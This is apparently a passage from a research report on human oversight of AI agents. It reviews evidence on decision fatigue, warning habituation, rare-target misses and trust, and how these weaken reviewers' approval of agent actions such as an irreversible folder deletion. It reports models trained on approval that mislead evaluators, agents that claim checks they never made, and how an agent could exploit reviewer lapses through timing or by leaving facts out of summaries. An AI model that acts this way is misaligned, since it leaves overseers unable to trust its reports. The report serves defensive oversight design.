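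One suspected cause is training on human approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to score well on automatic stand-ins for human judgement. They gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. People approved the models' work more often after the training, although it was hardly more accurate. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 59% to 35%. In the programming task, the share of wrong programs they caught fell by 18 percentage points.

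The reading task in Wen and colleagues' study comes close to comparing a neutral report with a curated one. Each question had two possible answers, and they compared how often reviewers caught the error on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The wrong answer was therefore the same each time, and only the argument for it changed. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. This supports one link in the feared loop between approvals and training, though the reviewers worked under short time limits and the models were far weaker than today's.

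The 2026 studies by Yang and colleagues and by Smyth and colleagues add recent evidence on misleading reports. They don't establish what causes these reports, because neither study compared the same model before and after training. They also didn't test whether the reports led people to approve more bad work.

### What the disk-space summary must contain

To judge the deletion, a reviewer needs to know what the command would destroy and whether anyone could get it back. The summary also has to separate facts on record from the agent's own beliefs. For the disk-space request, it might look like this:

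| Question | Entry in the summary | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Does anything not fit the label? | Yes: 31 files of customer logs from last month | File listing, compared with the build tool's list of outputs |
| Does another copy of those files exist? | No | Backup system |
| What will the command do? | Permanently delete 18,200 files (40 gigabytes) | Trial run that changes nothing |
| What did the agent examine? | The folder's name and 2 of its 60 subfolders | Log |
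| What is the agent assuming? | The next build will recreate everything | Agent; not checked |
| What else could free the space? | 35 gigabytes of downloaded packages | Disk-usage listing |

The first two entries are enough to justify a refusal. They come first because few people would find 31 log files in a list of 18,200. If nobody has looked for a backup, the second entry should read "not checked", since a reviewer could mistake a blank or a tick for good news. The source column matters because agents often claim checks they didn't make.

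An automated comparison with the log can help find such claims. Yang and colleagues built a checker that scored 93% on a measure averaging its performance on faithful and unfaithful reports. Simply asking the same model to look for unfaithful claims scored about 13 points lower. In the disk-space example, such a checker could flag "contains only build files" as unsupported, because the log would show that the agent had opened only two subfolders. But it couldn't find the customer logs if the agent never listed them, so a person or another program would have to look in the folder.

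Zhong and colleagues propose a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them, so that the summary can list the actual effects. When agents could see these effects in tests, they detected and reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the job to the agent, but the user could still reject them. The disk-space deletion could easily be another such case, because the agent meant to empty the folder. The list of changes would therefore need to show file types and dates, because the reviewer would already expect to see "18,200 files deleted".

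## Deciding whether decision fatigue is real

A good summary could still fail if the reviewer reads it at a bad time. Decision fatigue is the claim that making many decisions in itself makes later ones worse. If the claim is right, a reviewer may be more likely to approve the request to delete "old build files" as the fortieth decision of the day than as the first, even with the same summary.

Decision fatigue is supposed to impair people because of the decisions they have already made, even if they slept well and are only a few hours into an ordinary day. This is separate from the effect of sleeping badly or working a double shift, which does lead people to make more mistakes and gives a company good reason to keep them from approving irreversible deletions.

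### The theory that self-control runs out

The idea grew out of the psychologist Roy Baumeister's strength model, in which exerting self-control uses up a limited resource. Psychologists call the resulting state ego depletion. In 2008, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues applied the model to decisions and reported that people who had made a series of choices between consumer goods tolerated less pain afterwards.

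A typical experiment on ego depletion has two tasks. The first demands self-control from one group but not the other, and the second measures how much self-control each group has left. For *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) had 23 laboratories run the same two-task experiment with a total of 2,141 people. The groups differed by 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

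Baumeister and Vohs objected that researchers had used this version of the task less than earlier versions. Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory* accepted the point but doubted that they would have raised it after a positive result. Hagger and Chatzisarantis called their replication "only one source" of data, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Replication project investigates self-control as limited resource* (2016).

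Vohs then led a larger test with 3,531 people in 36 laboratories, reported in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021). Each laboratory used one of two procedures. The effect was 0.06 standard deviations and not statistically significant. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than one from the other group about 52% of the time. The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of around 0.30 standard deviations.

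Some evidence still supports the theory. In an exploratory analysis, Vohs and colleagues found a larger effect among people who reported more fatigue. The tasks might deplete only the people they tire, or people who find the tasks hard might both perform badly and feel tired. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) reports a significant effect of 0.10 standard deviations among 1,775 people in 12 laboratories. The effect rose to 0.16 when the researchers excluded people who might have responded at random. Even 0.16 is small, so the laboratory evidence gives little reason to expect large changes in a reviewer's decisions.

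The replications don't settle whether decision fatigue exists, because a short laboratory task is a poor substitute for a day of hard cases. Other theories could also explain why decisions might get worse. *Intensive care physicians’ experiences of decision fatigue* describes one in which mental fatigue signals that further effort may bring less benefit than some other use of the time. In another, people who feel short of mental resources narrow their attention to immediate goals. Under either theory, a reviewer could stop opening folders late in the day even if they hadn't run out of any mental resource.

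### The parole judges

The best-known field evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings made by eight Israeli judges on 50 days, mostly on parole requests. A judge considered 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and two food breaks divided the day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After a break, the share returned to about 65%.

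Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated rulings wore the judges down, so they increasingly chose the easier option of keeping the prisoner in prison. Refusals did seem easier: they took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and the written verdicts were about half as long. When the researchers analysed the number of earlier cases and the minutes spent on them together, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. This hints that deciding matters more than elapsed time, but the two measures were too closely correlated to separate their effects well. The study also didn't measure fatigue directly and couldn't distinguish the effects of food, rest and mood.

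The fall to almost zero exaggerates what usually happened, because sessions varied in length and the last positions contain few cases. If we count only 80% of the cases in each session, the fall is about 45 percentage points instead of 65.

A causal conclusion is justified only if weaker cases didn't tend to come later in a session. According to Danziger and colleagues, the order depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and judges chose their breaks without knowing the details of the next case. Prisoners' records also looked similar early and late in a session.

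Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the order of cases wasn't random. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) summarises their objections. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole. Judges might also try to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained after they controlled for legal representation, but Glöckner points out that they didn't report whether it was as steep.

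### A simulated judge who never tires

Glöckner showed that much of the pattern could appear even with cases in random order and a perfectly rational judge. The simulation has four steps:

1. Generate 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% deserve a favourable ruling, as in the real data.
2. Give each case a length, with favourable cases taking longer on average, again as in the real data.
3. Let the judge hear cases in sessions of up to 60 minutes. If the next case would run over the limit, the judge takes a break and hears it first in the next session.
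4. Calculate the share of favourable rulings at each position in a session, as Danziger and colleagues did.

With 15 minutes left, nearly every case fits. With five minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. The share of favourable rulings among the cases that still fit is

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 13%

The postponed cases more often end in favourable rulings, so they raise the share of favourable rulings at the start of the next session. Sessions with many quick refusals also fit more cases, so the last positions come mainly from those sessions. In the simulation, the share of favourable rulings fell from about 45% to almost zero over a session, although the judge treated every case correctly.

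This explanation assumes that the judge can roughly guess how long the next case will take. The judge might guess from the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges received no details in advance. The pattern disappears from the simulation if the judge has no foresight. A fall of about 15 percentage points returns if neighbouring rulings tend to be alike and the analyst drops the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues did in their main graph.

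Glöckner estimates that scheduling could explain a fall of 15 to 45 points. Scheduling can't easily explain why judges were so lenient at the start of the day, since they were unlikely to have postponed a case overnight. Glöckner couldn't check any of this against the original records because the people who supplied them didn't allow the researchers to share them.

### Why the size of the effect matters

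Glöckner also converted the fall from 65% to 5% into a standardised effect of 1.96 standard deviations. That is about as large as the difference in height between young Dutch men and women. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argues in a blog post that no plausible psychological cause could produce an effect this large. If hunger or mental depletion affected people this strongly, he writes, society "would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45", and nobody would schedule surgery before lunch.

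This is a strong argument against mental fatigue as the whole explanation, but fatigue could still have a smaller effect alongside those of scheduling and lawyers. By the same conversion, a fall from 65% to 20% is about 1.1 standard deviations, which is still far more than one would expect from ego depletion experiments.

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the original study, analysed 804 newly collected parole rulings from the same setting. Favourable rulings fell from about 60% early in a session to about 30% late in it, a drop of about 0.7 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that the drop is smaller than in the original study partly because they kept the last 5% of cases in each session.

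Meier and colleagues confirmed that prisoners heard later were less likely to have a lawyer, but this seems to explain little of the fall in parole rates. Prisoners in the first three cases of a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than those heard later, and prisoners with a lawyer had an 18-point higher chance of parole. Multiplying the two gives a difference in parole rates of only about three points. Meier and colleagues also found the order effect when they analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately.

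They also tested Glöckner's explanation that judges postpone long cases until after a break. That would make cases longer at the start of a session, but length hardly changed with position. Removing the first three or last three cases of each session made the order effect smaller but didn't eliminate it. Scheduling is therefore probably not the main cause of the order effect in the new data.

It is less clear that the order was random. In 2011, the researchers wrote that lawyers' arrival times determined it, with rare exceptions. In 2025, they wrote that, according to officials, the prison service had set it randomly, with some changes when vans or lawyers were late. Only about 40% of the prisoners in the new data had a lawyer. Both accounts could produce an order unrelated to the merits of the cases, but they describe different procedures, and the statistical controls can't cover everything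 a judge heard.

The new analysis makes an order effect more credible, but it doesn't show that making decisions caused it. Meier and colleagues list mental fatigue, general tiredness, hunger and mood as possible causes. Their main question, whether early release reduces reoffending, doesn't depend on which is right. They also cite a study that found the opposite pattern in asylum courts, where judges were less likely to grant asylum to applicants they heard earlier.

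### Comparing tired and fresh nurses at the same time of day

The best recent test comes from Sweden's telephone medical advice service. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) collected data on 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses. For each call, a nurse rates how urgently the patient needs to see someone in person, on a five-point scale from "wait" to "immediately".

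The study is a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan and accepted it in principle before the researchers had access to the new data. This prevented them from choosing whichever analysis gave the most striking result. That is especially useful for studying decision fatigue, because the theory is vague about what tired people will do. Researchers have interpreted increases in refusals by judges, prescriptions by doctors and emergency referrals by nurses all as signs of decision fatigue.

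Andersson and colleagues predicted in advance that tired nurses would more often give the rating they usually gave for that type of call. They also predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings on average, since sending a patient to be seen is a safe choice that avoids further questions.

Their main comparison used 9,648 calls from the afternoon hours when two shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had handled about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had been there for 0.6 hours and had handled about four. Both groups took calls from the same queue at the same time, so neither should have had systematically harder patients. In a second comparison, they looked at busy runs of calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes.

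| Comparison | Outcome | Effect of expected fatigue | 95% interval | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late or early in shift | Nurse's usual rating | Odds ratio 1.07 | 0.94 to 1.20 | 67 |
| Late or early in shift | Urgency | 0.050 standard deviations | −0.002 to 0.102 | 22 |
| Before or after break | Nurse's usual rating | Odds ratio 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.06 | 26 |
| Before or after break | Urgency | −0.041 standard deviations | −0.103 to 0.020 | 48 |

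An odds ratio above 1 or an urgency effect above 0 would support decision fatigue. In the break comparison, both estimates were slightly below those values.

A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another:

Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the data if there is no effect / probability of the data if fatigue has the predicted effect

The probability that decision fatigue is false depends on both the Bayes factor and what someone believed beforehand. A person who thought decision fatigue was 90% likely (odds of 9 to 1) should lower those odds to 9 to 22, a probability of 29%, after seeing a Bayes factor of 22 against it.

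These Bayes factors also depend on how large an effect the fatigue hypothesis allows. For the urgency ratings, which run from 0 to 4, Andersson and colleagues allowed effects with a standard deviation of 10 points. Most of those effects are impossible on that scale, so a small observed difference counts heavily against the hypothesis. Suppose they had instead allowed effects of around 0.2 standard deviations, the size they designed the study to detect. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, the urgency result for the overlapping shifts would then favour fatigue by about 1.4 to 1, which is close to no evidence either way.

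The 95% intervals are a safer guide than the Bayes factors. For the overlapping shifts, they are compatible with an increase in urgency of up to about 0.10 standard deviations, or with nurses giving their usual rating in about 53% of calls instead of 48%. Large effects of the predicted kind are therefore unlikely in this setting, but the study can't exclude small ones.

The same data show how easily someone could mistake a change in callers for decision fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 in the morning, 19.3% at around 6 in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. An analysis by time of day would have made this rise look like growing fatigue, but different patients call at different hours, and ordinary clinics close in the evening, so more of the evening callers may need emergency care.

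Andersson and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested one version of the theory in one organisation, whose nurses use software that guides them through symptoms. They didn't ask nurses how tired they felt, and they inferred shifts and breaks from the timing of calls, so some "breaks" may have been paperwork. They accept that there could be a weaker effect, or one that occurs only in certain settings.

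A nurse has to talk to the caller before giving a rating, but a person reviewing an agent's actions can approve a deletion in a second without reading anything. Fatigue might have more effect when the work is so easy to skip. The study measured changes in ratings, not whether the ratings were correct, so it would have missed errors if ratings were too high as often as they were too low.

### Doctors, surgeons and analysts

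Many more field studies support decision fatigue, and some report large effects. In research that Andersson and colleagues summarise, doctors prescribed more antibiotics and opioids later in the day. In a study of an orthopaedic clinic, surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift and about 20% of the last. Two of that study's researchers, Emil Persson and Gustav Tinghög, later worked on the Swedish test, which did not find such an effect.

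A weakness of many of these studies is that patients are not randomly assigned to appointment times. If clinic staff book the clearest candidates for surgery first, the share of patients scheduled for an operation will fall during the day even if surgeons never tire. Patients also choose their times, and someone in severe pain may come at a different hour from someone who needs a routine check.

*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) examines about two million visits to Israeli army clinics. Some decisions changed over the day, but others that earlier researchers had linked to fatigue didn't.

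| Decision | Visits at 8:00 | Visits at 12:00 | Visits at 13:00 | Visits at 16:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick leave | 12.4% | 10.9% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Exemption from specific duties | 7.8% | 5.9% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Emergency referral | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Antibiotics for respiratory infection | 9.7% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| X-ray for lower back pain | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Gutman and colleagues attribute the fall in sick leave and the rise in emergency referrals to doctors choosing options that save effort and suit the army. They adjust for each doctor's habits but not for which soldiers come at which hour. A soldier who wakes up ill has an obvious reason to come early and to need the day off. The lack of a consistent trend in antibiotics also counts against fatigue, since the researchers chose that measure because earlier work suggested fatigue affects it. With this many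 visits, differences between patients are a bigger worry than chance, and a larger sample wouldn't correct for them.

The financial evidence has a similar problem. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts. Analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day, and they relied more on shortcuts such as rounded numbers. The analysis measured the quality of decisions as well as their direction, because forecasts can be compared with what companies later earned. But accuracy may fall because analysts begin with the companies they know best. Analysts may also issue many forecasts on days when many companies publish results, and having less time for each would cause the same errors as fatigue.

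Measuring fatigue directly would help to separate these causes. *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue* describes a study of five intensive care doctors over 38 twelve-hour shifts. The researchers counted the doctors' decisions and recorded sleepiness separately from decision fatigue. Five doctors are too few for firm conclusions, and the researchers call the work exploratory. Recording the two separately is still useful, because a doctor who is drowsy at the end of a shift needs sleep whether or not decision fatigue is real.

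### When a late request would have an advantage

An agent's request could benefit from decision fatigue by arriving late only if earlier decisions made the reviewer worse at judging it. The change would also have to favour approval and be large enough to alter some decisions, and whoever shapes the request would need some control over when the reviewer sees it.

A serious difficulty is that the theory doesn't predict whether tired reviewers will approve more requests or fewer. In the parole study, judges who had made many decisions refused more requests, supposedly because refusal left things as they were. If reviewers in the disk-space example behaved the same way, they would be less likely to approve deleting the folder late in the day, and the customer logs would be safer. If they instead chose whatever took the least effort, they might approve the deletion, because refusing often means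 explaining why or finding the space elsewhere.

Any effect is also likely to be small. Suppose fatigue did favour approval, by 0.10 standard deviations, the upper end of the Swedish interval for urgency. If reviewers refuse an action when their suspicion passes a fixed threshold, a catch rate of 60% would fall to about 56%. This conversion is rough, and urgency ratings are only indirect evidence about approvals, but an agent would still gain far less from fatigue than from leaving the customer logs out of its report.

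An agent can often choose when during a task to ask for approval, but it usually can't control the reviewer's working hours or how many other decisions they have already made. A company can remove much of the agent's control over timing by holding non-urgent requests until a set time.

Decision fatigue therefore fails the replication requirement for an exploitable bias, and the evidence on its size and direction is too weak to justify limiting how many decisions a person makes per day. Ordinary tiredness is a separate reason to limit long hours and night work. Postponing an irreversible deletion until the next morning can also be sensible, because it gives someone time to check what is in the folder.

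An auditor who suspects decision fatigue could copy the Swedish design. The auditor would randomly assign requests that arrive at 3 p.m. to reviewers who started work at either 8 a.m. or 2:30 p.m., then compare the two groups' catch rates and false alarm rates. Comparing morning requests with afternoon ones would be much less informative, because agents may ask for different things at different hours. For example, if disks tend to fill up late in the day, most deletion requests will arrive then.

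Such a comparison could also help explain why Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations would account for only about two points of that 12-point fall, so if the fall is real, most of it probably has another cause.

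## Allowing for habituation and rare dangerous actions

Anthropic's testers may have caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session for reasons other than decision fatigue. Reviewers may stop noticing prompts that look alike, stop expecting danger, lose concentration over time, or come to trust an agent whose earlier requests were harmless. In the disk-space example, the request to delete "old build files" might be the fortieth prompt of the day and look just like the 39 before it.

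### Prompts that look alike

On the usual account of habituation, people form a mental model of a prompt when they first see it. If a later prompt matches that mental model, they rely on the model and look less closely at the prompt. People can habituate without being tired or deciding to stop reading.

*Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) reports brain scans of 22 people who looked at 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screenshots, six times each. Fifteen brain regions responded to repetition, and in 13 of them activity fell steadily over the six showings. Another 20 images appeared only once, to check that general fatigue wasn't causing the fall. Some regions responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screenshots, but their response to warnings faded just as much.

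*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people ignore warnings, which brain activity doesn't show. In a three-week field experiment, 102 students installed and ranked phone apps from an online store. The researchers told them to refuse any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos, and quizzed them to check that they knew the list. Each student saw about five permission warnings per weekday, and 37% of the warnings included a dangerous permission. One group's warnings always looked the same, while the other group's changed in colour, layout or animation.

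Both groups began by refusing 87% of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, the group with the fixed design refused 55% and the group with the varied design refused 76%. Decision fatigue probably didn't cause the decline, because participants saw only five warnings a day. Rarity probably didn't either, because more than a third of the warnings were for dangerous apps.

Varying the design prevented about 21 points of the 32-point fall, which is the best estimate of how much repeating the same design contributed. The other 11 points could be habituation that the changes didn't prevent. But nothing bad happened to students who installed a dangerous app, so they may also have learned that the warnings didn't matter.

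A day or more without warnings roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse the next dangerous app, though the 95% interval just includes no effect. In a separate brain-imaging experiment with 15 people over five days, Vance and colleagues also found that attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to stop the decline across the week.

Reviewers may be habituated to a type of prompt they have never seen. In an online experiment for *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) found that habituation to a frequent, harmless notification carried over to a security warning that appeared only once. The effect depended on how similar the two looked, and the researchers attribute it to that similarity, not to fatigue. An agent's request to delete a folder may use the same box and buttons as its request to list the folder's contents, so dozens of harmless listing requests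 could weaken the reviewer's response to the first deletion request.

People can also miss new content when it appears in a familiar design. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* cites an experiment in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% immediately noticed when its content changed. Anthropic's study similarly placed one dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and the catch rate was 13.6%. The closeness of the two figures is probably a coincidence.

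The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Spending less time can be sensible, because rereading the same message tells them little. It becomes a problem when a prompt looks the same but applies to a different folder.

### Browser warnings that people heed

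People don't always ignore warnings. In a 2013 paper, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analyzed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites and a quarter of Chrome's. These warnings are rare, fill the whole page and are usually right.

In a 2013 study, users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. Kirwan and colleagues note that people were least likely to heed warnings about the most common type of connection error, which the study interpreted as a sign of "warning fatigue". But common connection errors often come from harmless, badly configured sites, so some of these users may have judged the risk correctly.

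Later evidence also suggests that habituation isn't the main problem with modern browser warnings. In 2018, Robert Reeder and colleagues published a survey of more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users, who explained their response to a real warning just after seeing it. Their reasons varied with the situation, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. People may not notice their own habituation, though, so a survey could underestimate it.

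Permission prompts for agents are more like the warnings people ignore than the ones they pay attention to, because the prompts are frequent, look alike and are nearly always about something harmless.

### Missing what is rare

Reviewers could miss a dangerous request even if every prompt looked different, because such requests are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for objects in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of images did.

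Fleck and Mitroff replicated the result in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) and offered a more hopeful explanation. Ten people searched images for tools among other objects. They missed 10% of the tools when half the images contained one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when 2% did. Another ten people, who could press a key to correct their previous answer, missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Many of the errors therefore came from answering "nothing there" too quickly rather than from failing to see the tool. A reviewer who clicks "approve" and realises a moment later that the folder contained logs has made the same kind of error, but can correct it only if the deletion hasn't run yet.

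Fleck and Mitroff doubted that this would matter in radiology, where doctors spend much longer on each image. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists directly. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session. The last two columns of the table come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart (sensitivity, *d′*) from how much evidence they need before reporting danger (the criterion, *c*):

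*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve.

| Setting | Share with cancer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | About 1% | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory | 50% | 88% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

In the clinic, the radiologists needed more evidence before reporting a cancer. But if that had been the only change, the false alarm rate would have fallen to about 10%. The published rates therefore suggest that they were also worse at telling cancers from healthy cases, although chance could explain part of this because there were only 50 healthy cases. The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was, but as Evans and colleagues point out, one would expect doctors to try harder with patients who seemed real.

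Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyzed 62 comparisons from 29 publications in their meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. Small studies reported larger shifts, which is a sign of publication bias, so the true average is probably lower.

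Feedback after every decision made the shift larger. When nearly every case is harmless, feedback mostly confirms that nothing was wrong, so people may learn to expect no harm. Reviewers of agent actions often get similarly one-sided feedback, because they can soon learn that a deletion they refused was harmless but may not hear about a bad approval for weeks.

Each kind of dangerous action is rarer than dangerous actions as a whole. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a mobile game about baggage screening. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to recognise. If one request in 500 is dangerous, a reviewer may see a request to delete a build folder that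 contains the only copy of something just once in several years.

People are better at spotting targets when targets are more common. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that newly trained airport screeners were better at catching weapons in a batch of bags that contained many, and that the improvement lasted into the next batch, where weapons were rare again. However, *Detecting rare targets*, a guide from the British security research centre CREST, says that long experience of how often targets appear outweighs recent cases, so one day with many dangerous prompts may not undo the effect of months of harmless ones.

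### Watching for a long time

Research on vigilance began with experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948. People watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Later researchers found similar declines in many monitoring tasks.

The signals in these experiments vanished within moments, so a brief lapse of attention was enough to miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the images in screening tasks stay visible until the expert moves on. A permission prompt also stays on screen until it is answered, so someone whose attention wanders can still come back and read it. The classic findings apply better to a person who watches an agent's actions scroll past and has to stop it in time. If the agent opens a folder, lists its files and deletes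 them within a few seconds, anyone who looks away will miss the file names.

Loss of vigilance could still indirectly affect how people respond to approval prompts, because a bored reviewer may click "approve" to get back to other work. Experiments on long monitoring tasks provide only indirect evidence of this.

### Trust after many safe requests

An agent that has made 50 harmless requests has given the reviewer some reason to trust it. Suppose a reviewer starts with no idea how often the agent's requests are bad, so every rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. After *n* harmless requests and no bad ones, the probability that the next request is bad is

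1 / (*n* + 2)

This chance of a bad action is 1.9% after 50 requests and 0.5% after 200. After 50 requests, a 30-second check that always reveals a bad action is therefore worth making only if the damage would take more than 26 minutes to repair. After 200, the damage would have to take more than 101 minutes to repair. So a sensible reviewer will check less over time, but should still check a deletion that could destroy a month of customer logs.

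This calculation assumes that past requests resemble the next one and that the reviewer would have noticed if any had been bad. Fifty harmless file listings are little evidence that a deletion is safe. An approved deletion seems harmless until someone needs the missing files, so a reviewer may count several bad actions as evidence that the agent is reliable.

Users give agents more freedom as they gain experience. According to the notes site jc-aiwiki, a study that Anthropic published in February 2026 found that automatic approval rose from 20% among new users to over 40% among experienced ones. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that users' reliance on the agent grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, and interprets this as growing trust. It also reports that Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic's hardest internal tasks doubled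 from August to December, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved. Another possible explanation for the higher rate among experienced users is that people who distrust an agent stop using it.

The practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed described becoming less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The researchers warn that repeated approval may therefore reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines instead of trust. Tools that use past approvals to decide what to allow could then automatically allow actions because a reviewer had approved similar ones without paying attention.

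### Telling the mechanisms apart

The changes that would raise the catch rate should differ by mechanism. Some entries in the table come from the experiments above, and others are only inferences from how each mechanism works.

| Mechanism | Rest break | New appearance | Higher share of bad requests | Feedback on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Partial recovery | Improvement | Little change if prompts still look alike | Improvement if misses have visible consequences |
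| Low prevalence | Little change | Little change | Improvement, perhaps with more false alarms | Worse if it mostly confirms that requests were safe |
| Loss of vigilance | Improvement | Brief improvement at most | Some improvement | Some improvement |
| Learned trust | Little change | Little change | Improvement once reviewers discover the bad requests | Improvement after a miss, more trust after safe requests |
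| Decision fatigue | Improvement | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Changing how the approval prompt looks is the best test for habituation. Low prevalence and learned trust are harder to separate, because both depend on what the reviewer expects. An auditor could tell reviewers that the next requests come from a new, untested agent, while keeping the prompt design and the mix of requests the same. If reviewers then catch a larger share of the dangerous requests, they had probably come to trust the old agent. The catch rate of reviewers who had only stopped noticing the prompts should change much less, although the announcement might make anyone more alert for a while.

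The data on agent approvals can't separate most of these mechanisms. As the session went on, Anthropic's testers had seen more harmless prompts, spent longer on the task, made more decisions and gained more reason to trust the agent, so their falling catch rate is consistent with every mechanism in the table.

Comparing studies gives some support to the idea that people miss more bad actions when those actions are rare. People caught 60% of the bad actions in Yan's experiment, where 39% of actions were bad, and 13.6% in Anthropic's study. When targets were rare, the catch rate fell by 0.95 standard deviations in the 2005 search experiment and by 0.65 among the radiologists. Falls of that size would reduce Yan's 60% to between 24% and 35%. By this rough calculation, rarity could explain more than half, but not all, of the gap between Yan's and Anthropic's results. This assumes that rarity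 affects reading a command as it affects searching an image, and the studies also differed in other ways.

Motivation may explain some of the rest. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people who want to do well miss fewer rare targets. Anthropic's testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less motivated.

### A year of prompts

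Suppose an agent shows a reviewer 200 prompts a day and one in 500 is dangerous. The reviewer would see a dangerous prompt every two and a half days on average. About two-thirds of days would have none (0.998^200 ≈ 0.67), so on most days a reviewer who approved everything would make no mistake.

In a year of 250 working days, the reviewer sees 50,000 prompts, of which 100 are dangerous. Anthropic's testers had a catch rate of 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer would miss 83 dangerous prompts a year at the first rate and 95 at the second, so the decline over a session accounts for at most 12 misses a year. A company that only prevents the decline, for example with rest breaks, would still have the other 83.

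Even a careful reviewer who catches 80% of dangerous actions would miss 20 a year, and one of those could delete the customer logs.

At a false alarm rate of 3%, the same reviewer would also refuse about 1,500 acceptable requests a year. At a catch rate of 17%, only about one refusal in 90 would stop anything dangerous, so the reviewer would learn from experience that refusing is usually a mistake.

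### What vendors mean by "approval fatigue"

Companies that build agents often call the whole problem approval fatigue. Anthropic uses the term for people who "stop paying close attention to what they're approving" after many prompts. This definition doesn't specify a cause, and other writers give different ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* attributes approval fatigue to habituation, while Zhong and colleagues link it to decision fatigue.

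The term also covers people who switch prompts off. Zhong and colleagues describe users who accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. These users decide on hundreds of future actions at once, possibly while fully alert, so neither a break nor a new design would restore their attention.

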